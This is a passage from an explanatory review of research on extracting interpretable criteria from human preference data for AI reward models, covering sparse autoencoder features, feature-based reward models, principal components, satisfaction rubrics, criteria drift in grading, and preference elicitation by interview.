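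The team scored predictions by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher chance of "A wins" to a random pair that A won than to a random pair that A lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Dataset | Sparse features | Full embedding difference | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
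| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 |

LMArena is the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and the Reddit labels come from upvotes on comments. The reward model is a fine-tuned language model with three billion parameters.

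On LMArena, a few readable features predict votes almost as well as the reward model. On HH-RLHF, they achieve only 30% of its improvement over guessing. Much of that loss occurs before the autoencoder is applied, since even the full embedding difference scores only 0.647. The embeddings cover the answers but not the prompt, and whether a refusal is a good answer depends on whether the prompt asked for help with a burglary or for a recipe. Adding terms for how the prompt and the answers interact raised the embedding score on HH-RLHF to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789.

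Features can predict people's choices without resembling their reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices in writing, which the method didn't use. GPT-5 judged whether the explanations for 5,000 pairs mentioned any of the four active features. It found that 60.4% did, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

The difference of 27 points is real evidence, but the test is lenient. GPT-5 was told to ignore direction, so an annotator's praise for a discussion of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The high rate for random features suggests that many feature names are broad enough to fit an explanation by chance. For example, "Directly answers with concrete, practical suggestions" would match a lot of what annotators write.

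Three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 features that predicted choices. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. In a comparison on five datasets, 43 of the method's top 50 features had a statistically significant effect on choices, compared with 28 of 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The older method did not detect LMArena users' dislike of refusals, but it performed comparably on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and some of its principles added information that the features lacked.

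### Datasets that contradict each other

The table gives one liked and one disliked feature from each dataset, with the change in predicted win rate, in percentage points, after controlling for length.

| Dataset | Raised the win rate | Lowered the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | headings, lists and bold text (+19) | refusing the request (−31) |
| HH-RLHF | neutral tone without profanity (+14) | going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
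| PRISM | informative answer of several sentences (+44) | declining to give opinions on controversial topics (−14) |
| Community Alignment | concrete, practical suggestions (+36) | prose instead of lists (−48) |
| Reddit | anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance (+10) | brief reply without substance (−12) |

LMArena users voted against refusals more strongly than against anything else, while HH-RLHF's annotators favoured answers that deflected unethical requests. GPT-5-mini labelled 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset so that the datasets could be compared. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but was the most disliked of the 12 features on PRISM. Reddit users favoured a critical stance, while Community Alignment's annotators disliked it.

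Developers often pool such datasets to train one reward model. If responses with jokes win 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 40% in another of the same size, the best single weight on jokes is zero, which fits neither dataset.

The contradictions don't prove that the groups hold different values, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. A joke is less welcome in PRISM's conversations about controversial topics than in a casual Reddit thread. In a clearer example from Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The topic was often irrelevant to the prompt. When one beginner asked for help building a website, the rejected answer opened with the environmental impact of an online presence. The annotators apparently disliked the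 irrelevance, but a reward model could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who had asked about it.

A feature may also stand for something that no annotator was judging. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different subsets of PRISM to compare its predictions on each pair with and without that pair in training. The strongest predictor of how well the reward model did was which language models had written the two answers. It had learned to recognise the style of models that people usually liked, and it memorised the exceptions. A PRISM feature such as avoiding the phrase "As an AI" (+5 points) may therefore partly identify which model wrote the answer. Movva and colleagues say that all their features correlate with people's choices but may not have caused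 them.

### Changing 1,000 labels

A feature has a value for every pair, so developers can use it to find the specific labels behind a pattern. The team selected the LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. In these pairs, one answer typically refused a toxic request and the other complied, and users nearly always chose the one that complied. The team reversed the labels on these pairs, trained a reward model on the relabeled data, and tested it on RewardBench 2.

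With the original labels, the reward model picked the right answer on 8.9% of the safety questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. After 1,000 reversals, it picked the right answer on 46.2%. The paper's headline 37% gain is this difference in percentage points. Accuracy in the other categories, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. The same correction also changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points on the Elo scale, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

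This experiment is the best evidence that the features are useful, because changing the labels that one feature picked out had a large effect in the area its name suggests and little effect elsewhere. However, it does not bring the reward model closer to LMArena users' preferences, because the team replaced the dislike of refusals that users had expressed in their votes with its own standard.

That standard is also debatable in individual cases. In one of the strongest examples of the feature, a user asked for a darkly comic interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, who seems to have eaten the other passengers. In the rejected answer, the model refused because the story implied harmful acts. Many readers would agree with the user who preferred the story. A developer who reverses labels in bulk would reverse that user's label along with those of users who preferred genuinely dangerous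 answers.

### A weight for each annotator

A single coefficient per feature hides disagreement among annotators. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so the team could let the coefficient vary from one annotator $a$ to another:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

For each feature, $\beta_j$ is the average effect on preferences and $\tau_j$ measures how much that effect differs between people. People differed most over prose instead of lists, which had an average effect of −0.37 and a $\tau_j$ of 0.42, nearly twice the next highest. Most annotators preferred lists, but the team estimates that 18% preferred prose. People hardly differed in how they responded to mentions of food or outdoor activities.

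Some effects also varied with country, education, gender or politics. For instance, annotators' political views predicted how they responded to sustainability and to spiritual reflections.

The team then tried personalising the weights. It fitted a general model to annotators who had made few choices, then adjusted the weight on prose for each of the others, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. Each adjustment started from the general weight, so an annotator with little data stayed close to the average. With 16 conversations, AUC on the person's other choices rose by 1.1%. When only a few conversations were used, those whose answers differed strongly in format worked better than random ones.

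The gain is small because, by design, only one weight changed. A chatbot can harmlessly learn that someone likes paragraphs, but if it learns their politics, it might tell them only what they already believe. With named features, a developer can adapt the chatbot to the formatting preference but not the political one. Community Alignment was the only dataset with enough choices per person for this test, and even its data were too sparse to adjust many weights at once.

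### Sparse autoencoders inside reward models

Movva and colleagues use the autoencoder to describe a dataset. Other researchers build one into the reward model, so that the score itself consists of features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained an autoencoder on the internal activity of Llama-3 8B, halfway through the network, while it read ordinary web text. They removed the network's later layers and trained a weight $w_i$ for each feature on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss:

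$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The result, SARM, has about 65,000 features, of which up to 192 are active for a given answer. GPT-4o named each feature from the texts that activated it. A feature for harmful actions and advice got a negative weight, and one for ethical considerations got a positive weight. Changing the weight on a safety feature raised scores for safe answers to risky prompts and barely moved other scores.

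Every SARM score is an exact sum, like ArmoRM's, but SARM needs no fixed list of qualities and no ratings. The feature names are again the weak part. For example, one of the three texts printed for the "ethical considerations" feature is an offer to answer further questions. Up to 192 features can contribute to a score, so a developer would also have to trust many such names.

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, while an older Skywork model trained on similar data scored 71.8. The sparse layer therefore did not make SARM less accurate than ordinary reward models of its generation. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4.

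*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used autoencoders that other researchers had already trained. It selected the 128 features active more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and the 128 with the opposite pattern. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the language model's internal activity. A small network scores an answer by how far the language model's activity points in these 256 directions. This requires training less than 1% of the parameters of an ordinary reward model.

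| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| All internal activity | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

In the second row, random directions, which stand for nothing in particular, came within three points of the selected ones on all three tests. A model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its directions represent criteria. Dengcan Liu and colleagues found better evidence for the selected directions when they trained language models. Models trained on data filtered by the sparse reward model scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than those trained on data filtered using all internal activity.

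Features can also help repair an existing reward model. *SteerRM* (2026) compares answers that have the same content but different formats to find features that respond to formatting. It then suppresses those features whenever the reward model scores an answer, which requires no retraining.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, object that an autoencoder learns its features separately from preferences, so the features may have nothing to do with what people want. They trained several kinds of model on about 700,000 preference pairs. The method of Movva and colleagues predicted 60.4% of choices and SARM 75.7%, while an ordinary single-score model predicted 83.5%. Wang and colleagues' own model is a mixture of experts, like ArmoRM, but sends each prompt mainly to one of its 20 experts. It predicted 83.8%, and its names had a fidelity of 0.38, compared with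 0.21 for the features of Movva and colleagues and 0.09 for SARM's.

The accuracy gap is a fair criticism of using 32 features as a reward model, though the collection includes mathematics, which the feature method deliberately excludes. The comparison of names is less fair. An expert's name gives the topic of the prompts it handles, such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", but doesn't explain what makes one solution better than another. Learning features without the labels also lets a developer see what a dataset could have measured.

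### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a much older way to find dimensions in data. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, applied it to preferences. They took the internal representation $\phi$ of each answer from an existing reward model and computed the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer:

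$$d_i = \phi(x_i, y_i^{w}) - \phi(x_i, y_i^{l}), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[d_i d_i^{\top}\big]$$

The principal components are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. Each is a separate scoring direction, and a weighted sum of them can represent one person's taste. To fit the weights, the team measures how well each direction predicts a few of that person's choices and gives more weight to the directions that predict them better.

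The PCA components contain almost no information about which answers people chose. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$ but leaves $d_i d_i^{\top}$ unchanged, so PCA would return the same components if annotators had made the opposite choice in every pair. The team also centres the data first, which subtracts the average difference between preferred and rejected answers, the simplest evidence of what people like. In the terms of Movva and colleagues, PCA finds measurable preferences, and expressed preferences enter only when someone sets the weights.

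Luo and colleagues argue for a closer link. They derive from the Bradley-Terry loss that the best scoring direction $w$ roughly satisfies $c\,\Sigma w = 2\lambda w$, where $\lambda$ is a positive penalty on large weights. They leave the constant $c$ unspecified, but their approximation makes it −1/4, and the only solution is then $w = 0$ because $\Sigma$ has no negative eigenvalues. They do say that the relationship is approximate and that the two methods are not equivalent.

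The components were still useful. In tests with a two-billion-parameter reward model, the first component was about as accurate on RewardBench as a scoring direction trained on the labels (73.5% against 73.3%), probably because the reward model had already learned from preferences and its largest internal differences followed what it had learned to score as quality. Some later components were accurate on particular qualities. The tenth chose the more humorous answer 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the trained direction. The team picked the best of 100 components for each quality after seeing the test results, which inflates such figures, but the best of 100 random guessers would score only about 64% on 80 pairs.

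With five example choices for each of five qualities, such as humour and scientific rigour, the weighted principal components reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for the single trained direction and 84.8% for weighted random directions. Most of the improvement therefore came from having many directions and a few examples of what the person wanted. Using principal components instead of random directions added about five points.

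Luo and colleagues did not try to name their thousands of components by examining each one, and doing so might not have worked. When Movva and colleagues replaced their autoencoder with PCA and kept the rest of the procedure, an average of only 4.9 of 32 components got a name that passed the fidelity test, compared with 19.6 for the autoencoder. Even the 32 embedding dimensions that varied most did better than PCA, at 12.7. Every pair has some value on every component, and the components must be at right angles, so one component can easily mix warmth, length and formality. Movva and colleagues used general text embeddings, however, and components from a reward model might be easier to name.

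## What can people supply besides a choice between two answers?

A single choice carries little information about the criteria behind it. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with mushroom foraging. A chef looking for flavour and a collector looking for exotic shapes may pick the same mushroom, so the choice alone doesn't reveal the reason for it. In the paper's experiments, a mushroom has six features, and a person's taste gives each feature a whole-number weight from −2 to 2, so there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible tastes. An error-free choice can at best rule out half of them, so narrowing them down to one takes at least 14 choices, and more if people make mistakes. Learning the criteria behind choices between AI answers is harder still, because nobody can list all the features of the answers in advance.

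People can supply richer signals, some of them through their ordinary behaviour in a conversation, which takes no extra effort. With more effort, they can compare answers feature by feature, grade or correct them, or answer interview questions about what they want.

### Satisfaction in conversation

Chatbot users thank the model, ask follow-up questions, correct its mistakes or rephrase a request it misunderstood. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, turned such behaviour into rubrics. Their method, Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics (SPUR), has three steps:

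1. Extract: GPT-4 reads a conversation that the user marked with a thumbs up or down, and lists up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. Summarise: GPT-4 condenses these lists in batches, carrying the rubric from one batch into the next, until it has ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.
3. Score: for a new conversation, GPT-4 decides whether each sign is present and, if so, rates its likely effect on the user's satisfaction from 1 to 10.

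The total is the sum of the satisfaction ratings minus the sum of the dissatisfaction ratings:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i - \sum_{j=1}^{10} d_j$$

If a user thanks the chatbot (7) but also corrects one of its facts (4), the conversation scores 3.

The team learned rubrics from about 400 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and from 5% of each of three smaller collections of task-oriented dialogues. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 100 for perfect predictions.

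| Method | Bing Copilot | MWOZ | SGD | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no rubric | 68.3 | 53.6 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4, two example conversations | 61.9 | 44.8 | 66.2 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4, features chosen by hand | 57.7 | 38.1 | 54.4 | 49.5 |
| Regression on text embeddings | 73.3 | 29.1 | 39.4 | 33.6 |
| SPUR | 75.4 | 59.0 | 72.6 | 66.3 |

The learned rubrics helped on all four, though by less than a point on SGD. They also differed a lot between systems. Of the 20 items in the rubrics for MWOZ, a booking chatbot, 14 were absent from Copilot's. Copilot's users were often dissatisfied with inaccurate information, while people making bookings disliked having to settle for an option they hadn't wanted.

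Some of the items indicate only that the user was satisfied. For example, "gratitude", one of Copilot's ten positive signs, shows that something pleased the user but not what it was, so a developer can't turn it into an instruction for the model. Items such as inaccurate information are closer to criteria because they describe the answer itself.

Users' messages reveal complaints that button ratings miss. Lin and colleagues ran classifiers for gratitude and negative feedback on a week of live conversations and found that users praised more with the thumbs button and complained more in words. Thumbs ratings alone would therefore overstate how happy users are.

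The team also tested an existing RLHF reward model, which scored only 40.7 to 58.6 on the three task-oriented collections. They suggest that reward models predict satisfaction poorly because these models learn from outside annotators rather than from the person in the conversation. That is plausible, but the team tested only one small reward model.

Later papers use SPUR as a baseline but change how it reaches a verdict. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) has to treat scores near zero as neutral, because SPUR predicts only satisfaction or dissatisfaction. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) has a judge list the matching items and then decide the verdict, which again leaves the weighting to the judge.

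### Asking which features matter

Peng and colleagues ask people which mushroom they prefer, and then whose colour, whose smell and so on. They assume that a mushroom's reward is a sum of separate rewards for its features, and train on both kinds of answer at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{choice}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{features}}$$

Both terms are Bradley-Terry losses. The first compares whole mushrooms, and the second adds up a comparison for each feature. The team found that weighting the two terms equally, with $\beta = 0.5$, worked best.

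They also ask people to describe in words what mattered. If someone mentions only colour and shape, the method infers that the other four features didn't affect the choice. It can then swap the two mushrooms' weights, for example, and assume that the person would still choose the same mushroom. With four unmentioned features there are $2^4 - 1 = 15$ ways to swap one or more, so one answer can yield up to 15 extra training pairs. This "pragmatic" part of the method relies on the ordinary assumption that people mention what is relevant and leave out what isn't.

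In simulations, the full method needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward than a method that used only choices. The advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered, because the method could rule out the other five. It also did better with real descriptions of flight preferences, which GPT-4 converted into lists of relevant features.

The team then recruited 36 people, with 12 answering each type of question. Those who compared every feature took longer and found it harder to describe their preferences than those who only chose between mushrooms. Those who also described the important features showed no significant increase in difficulty, frustration or time. It is odd that the group with the most to do reported less trouble, and with 12 people per group the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

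The researchers gave these participants reward functions and trained them to calculate how tasty each mushroom was, so they knew the criteria exactly and were not expressing their own tastes. The study shows that people can pass on criteria they already know, which is much easier than working out criteria they have never put into words.

The pragmatic inference could even do harm when the criteria are implicit. The person who critiqued the breezy message to the friend who lost his job complained of toxic positivity and didn't mention the other message's offer of coffee. The method would treat the offer as irrelevant and create a training pair in which the breezy message included it and still lost. If the offer had in fact swayed the reader, this pair would train the reward model to ignore it. Swapping features is also difficult in text, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, because a writer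 can't exchange the tone of two answers as cleanly as the weight of two mushrooms.

### Grading outputs to find the criteria

Grades become more informative when people add reasons. Annotators can explain a choice in writing, as some did for Community Alignment, and experts can attach comments to particular passages. But people may not know their reasons until they have graded for a while.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this while testing EvalGen, an interface that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. A developer can have GPT-4 suggest criteria, write them by hand, or grade at least five outputs first. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks, as Python code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. While the checks run, the developer marks outputs good or bad, one at a time.

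EvalGen uses the grades to pick the best check for each criterion. If $c$ is the share of bad outputs that a check catches and $f$ is the share of good outputs that it wrongly fails, its alignment with the grades is

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2c(1-f)}{c + (1-f)}$$

In a test on product descriptions, EvalGen used four checks, which caught 73% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 39% of the good ones, for an alignment of 66%. A fully automatic system called SPADE used nine checks, which caught 49% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed the same 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls the two systems tied, though EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs, so the test involved no independent users.

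Nine practitioners who had built products with language models took part in the user study. They checked the output of a model that was supposed to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked. Seven started with criteria, mostly ones GPT-4 suggested, and two started by grading outputs.

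Participants' standards changed as they graded outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. It took two forms, and the same five participants showed both. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. For example, two participants required the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first marked an output as bad if even one was not. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

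Another participant noticed that the model sometimes listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and became unsure whether that broke the rule about hashtags. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Of two others, one rejected "Nike" with or without the hash sign, and the other objected only to the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, a search for the hash character, which suited only the second. More grades could not have fixed this, because EvalGen used grades to choose among the candidate checks but not to write new ones.

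At the end, participants rated how much they agreed that the checks matched their grades, on a scale of 1 to 7. The nine ratings ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. Another reason the grades were unreliable is that one participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

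People need criteria to grade, but they also need to grade to find their criteria. They can get around this by alternating between the two, and several participants did return to change earlier grades. EvalGen made this awkward because participants had to finish the current round and start another to add a criterion. One participant thought the interface should force everyone to look at 20 examples first.

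Annotators' standards can drift as they grade, which is a problem for every method that learns from recorded judgments. Suppose an annotator rejects an output with one ordinary noun in the first ten minutes and accepts a similar output half an hour later. No fixed rubric about nouns can reproduce both grades, and a Bradley-Terry model would treat the difference as chance. The dataset would need to record the time of each judgment, and even then the later standard may not be better.

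Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced. They compare this with courts, where new cases keep changing how judges apply a standard. A 40-minute session is too short to show whether the criteria would eventually settle.

### Refinement or reaction?

Participants who relaxed "all" to "most" may have been sensibly correcting a rule that was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards because they had seen so many flawed outputs. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) looked at this more closely in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* by collecting criteria before and after people saw outputs.

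In one study, five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay users who had received help with nutrition or mathematics each read three prompts, such as a request for weight-loss advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three AI answers to each prompt and revised or added to their criteria. Five language models did the same.

The three groups wrote different kinds of criteria:

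| | Typical concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | professional standards and the person's long-term needs | recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar |
| Lay users | practical use, plain language and layout | list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts |
| Language models | whether the answer covers the prompt | offer clear dietary advice suited to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease |

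Some criteria conflicted. Given the answers on nutrition, one model produced a criterion requiring an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. A rubric that merged all the suggestions would contain both requirements.

Experts wrote down much of their specialist knowledge before they saw any answers. After seeing the answers, they focused more on presentation. The dietitians' average number of criteria about whether an answer was understandable rose from 0 in the first phase to 4.2 in the second. Their average for visual formatting rose from 0 to 1.4, and the teachers' rose from 0 to 1.8. All three groups also began to converge on features of the answers they had read, such as bullet points, worked examples and an encouraging tone.

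Szymanski and colleagues therefore question whether criteria drift is genuine. They compare it with overfitting, in which a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on other data. Someone who sees three answers with neat headings may start to require headings without having found a lasting standard.

Individual criteria suggest that people both draw on what they already know and react to the answers they read. One dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. The answer prompted the rule, but the objection came from professional knowledge and would apply to any weight-loss advice. A rule that foods should appear in a bulleted list looks more like a reaction, because the person who wrote it had read answers with clear formatting.

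The study can't measure how much of each kind of drift occurred. Everyone within a domain saw the same three answers to each prompt, so similar criteria could come from shared standards or shared examples. The researchers also asked participants to refine or add criteria in the second phase, which would produce some changes even if nobody's standards had changed. EvalGen's participants changed their criteria without such an instruction. A better test would show different answers to different people, then check whether their new criteria still predicted their judgments on a fresh set of answers.

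Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, and return later to look for errors and omissions. The EvalGen participant who wanted to see 20 examples first was in a different situation. A dietitian has years of training to apply to a question about sugar, whereas few people have a settled view on whether a hashtag counts as an entity. Szymanski and colleagues have not yet tested their workflow, or whether expert criteria lead to more reliable scores.

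### Learning from corrections

A person who can't state a criterion may still be able to fix a bad answer. *ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to programming courses, where instructors check AI-written feedback before students see it. The same feedback can suit one student's program but not another's. The ten instructors the team observed consulted the student's code in about 70% of 178 cases.

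ValiAssist infers a rule from an instructor's edit. For example, if an instructor adds an invitation to office hours to the feedback on a badly broken program, the system might propose adding one whenever the code has severe issues and the feedback doesn't mention office hours. A language model drafts several candidate rules. The system applies each one to the original feedback and keeps the rule whose result is closest to the instructor's version in word changes and meaning.

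An edit shows what should change but not when the change should apply to other students. In a test on 240 cases, the inferred rules were right 68% of the time about whether the feedback needed the change. Criteria that people had written in plain language did about as well, at 65%. The instructor therefore has to see where a rule applies and correct it, and ValiAssist helps by highlighting the text that triggered each condition. It also warns about conflicts between rules. If an instructor has a rule to remove code examples and then replaces a code example with pseudocode, the system flags the new rule as a refinement of the old one.

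Sixteen instructors each used ValiAssist and a version with criteria in plain language:

| | ValiAssist | Plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor's own criteria that the final feedback met | 91% | 57% |
| Accuracy after repairing faulty criteria | 77% | 32% |
| Average edits to criteria while checking feedback | 2.75 | 0.44 |

Instructors using ValiAssist repeatedly applied their criteria, looked at the results and revised the criteria. EvalGen's participants wanted this same back-and-forth, and drift in the criteria is part of ValiAssist's method.

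The 91% figure measures how well the feedback followed the instructors' stated criteria, not whether those criteria captured everything the instructors cared about or whether the feedback helped students. The comparison also changed two things, since ValiAssist both learned from edits and expressed its rules in a fixed when-then format. The format may explain much of the gain in repairing faulty criteria, because an instructor can see which condition failed. Five of the 16 instructors still preferred to create criteria by describing them, and one worried that working from edits encouraged too much attention to individual cases.

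### Interviews by a language model

People can also answer a language model's questions about what they want. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a model chooses each question based on the earlier answers. Suppose someone asks for articles about science and not finance. When the model asks about hobbies, they say they play tennis and read a lot about it, which their original request left out.

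In the published version of their study, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) report experiments with 388 people. GPT-4 interviewed some of them for five minutes, either making up examples for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open questions. Others spent the five minutes writing a description of their preferences or, for news articles only, labelling real examples. The team had first tried unrestricted conversation, but the model repeated itself and lost track of the task.

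GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new questions. Participants judged whether they would like 16 articles, whether stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable in 28 situations, and whether 54 email addresses were valid. The score was the probability GPT-4 gave the person's actual answer, with credit for reaching a good prediction early in the interview.

Open questions did better than written descriptions on articles and email addresses, and about as well on the moral questions. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing a description, and often less. A rerun with Mixtral, an open-weight model, gave similar results. On email addresses, however, only the interviews with made-up examples were significantly better than no interview. People may not know what they think about an odd address until they see one, much as EvalGen's participants needed to see the outputs.

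GATE produces a transcript, so a developer who wants explicit criteria still has to extract them. The interview may also have helped create some of the preferences in the transcript. Participants reported that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of, so the model may have uncovered a standard they already held or suggested a new one.

Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews influenced people's answers by comparing how people answered the test questions after an interview and after writing a description of their preferences. The share answering yes to each question was similar in both groups, which is some evidence that the interviews didn't push everyone in one direction. But the groups contained different people, so changes in opposite directions would cancel out. The comparison group had also just spent five minutes describing their preferences, which may have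 changed those preferences too.

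## Are the extracted criteria the ones people used?

Suppose a method reads thousands of choices and returns the criterion "prefer the better-sourced answer". The criterion might predict people's choices, describe their reasons, or name a quality that would change their choices if someone added or removed it. Each claim needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The criterion predicts choices | On new pairs, a judge matches more choices with the criterion than without it |
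| The criterion describes people's reasons | People's own accounts fit the pattern of their choices, and fit it better than an outsider's guess |
| Changing the quality would change the choice | People choose differently when an editor changes the sourcing and nothing else |

Most extraction methods test only whether their criteria predict people's choices. A criterion can predict choices without being one people used. For instance, a feature of the answers in PRISM may predict choices only because it reveals which language model wrote each answer.

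### Two rules for the same ten choices

If the preferred answer in each of ten pairs is both longer and better sourced, "prefer the longer answer" and "prefer the better-sourced answer" both reproduce all ten choices. Fitting weights can't separate the two criteria, just as it couldn't separate empathy from practical help in the job-loss messages. If the preferred answer leads by one unit on each quality in every pair, weights of 2 for length and 0 for sources fit exactly as well as 0 and 2, or as 5 and −3, which would mean that the person dislikes sources.

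Pairs in which the shorter answer is better sourced can show whether people prefer sourced answers or longer ones. Suppose people judge five such pairs and choose the better-sourced answer in four. Together with the ten earlier pairs, where both criteria matched every choice, "prefer sourced" matches 14 of 15 choices (93%) and "prefer longer" matches 11 (73%). Five pairs are too few to separate the criteria, because someone choosing at random would pick the better-sourced answer in at least four of them about 19% of the time.

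Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, separated these qualities using researchers' choices in 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. Their regression included each answer's length, unique content, number of citations, and how evenly the citations were spread over different sources. With the other qualities held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. The same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points, and length had no significant effect. The criterion "prefer the better-sourced answer" would therefore merge a preference for more diverse sources with a preference for fewer citations. However, a regression can separate only measured qualities, so the number of citations may stand for something else, such as text that is tiring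 to read.

Part of the difficulty is that a preference doesn't reveal which criteria each answer meets. In a weighted rubric, the labels recording this determine the preference but can't be recovered from it, as Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their PointRubric dataset has six criteria for each question, two with a weight of 3 and four with a weight of 1. There are 4,096 ways to label two answers on six criteria, and answer A wins in 1,806 of them, so learning that A won rules out only a little over half of the possibilities.

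Two judges can agree on which answer is better but disagree about what it did well. In an audit of that dataset, a human annotator and GPT-4o agreed on the better answer in 96.0% of 50 pairs, but on 90.9% of the criterion labels, weighted by importance.

### Agreement that owes nothing to the rubric

A judge may also agree with people because of preferences it learned in training, so its score without a rubric is the baseline for reconstruction accuracy. But comparing the two scores doesn't show how many verdicts the rubric changed. Suppose the judge matches 70 of 100 choices alone and 74 with the rubric. The rubric may have corrected four verdicts and changed no others, or corrected 14 and made ten correct ones wrong. Looking separately at the 30 pairs on which the unaided judge disagreed with people helps, because the rubric can add agreement only on those pairs. A generic rubric is a useful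 second baseline, because any list of criteria may make a judge read more carefully, as Auto-Rubric's results with randomly selected criteria suggest.

Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels, which tests whether a rubric can overcome the judge's own preferences. If the judge matches 70 of 100 original choices without a rubric, it will match 30 of the reversed ones, so a rubric that raises this to 60 must change at least 30 verdicts. But telling the judge to pick the worse answer would raise it to 70, so a high score doesn't show that the criteria are the ones people used.

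A developer could easily be wrong to assume that a criterion in a judge's prompt governs its verdicts, because instructions sometimes have little effect. Hou and colleagues had four language models judge the same scientific answers, and two of them, Gemma and Qwen, strongly favoured longer ones. Adding a sentence to the prompt to counter the length bias left at least 97% of each model's verdicts unchanged. All four models also favoured diverse sources, by 5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the researchers, although only the researchers could open the sources.

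### What people report about their own reasons

One way to check whether people used a criterion is to ask them why they chose as they did. Movva and colleagues relied on such reports when they compared features with annotators' written explanations. Psychologists have distrusted these reports since Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments.

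In one of their studies, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about position directly, almost all denied that it had mattered.

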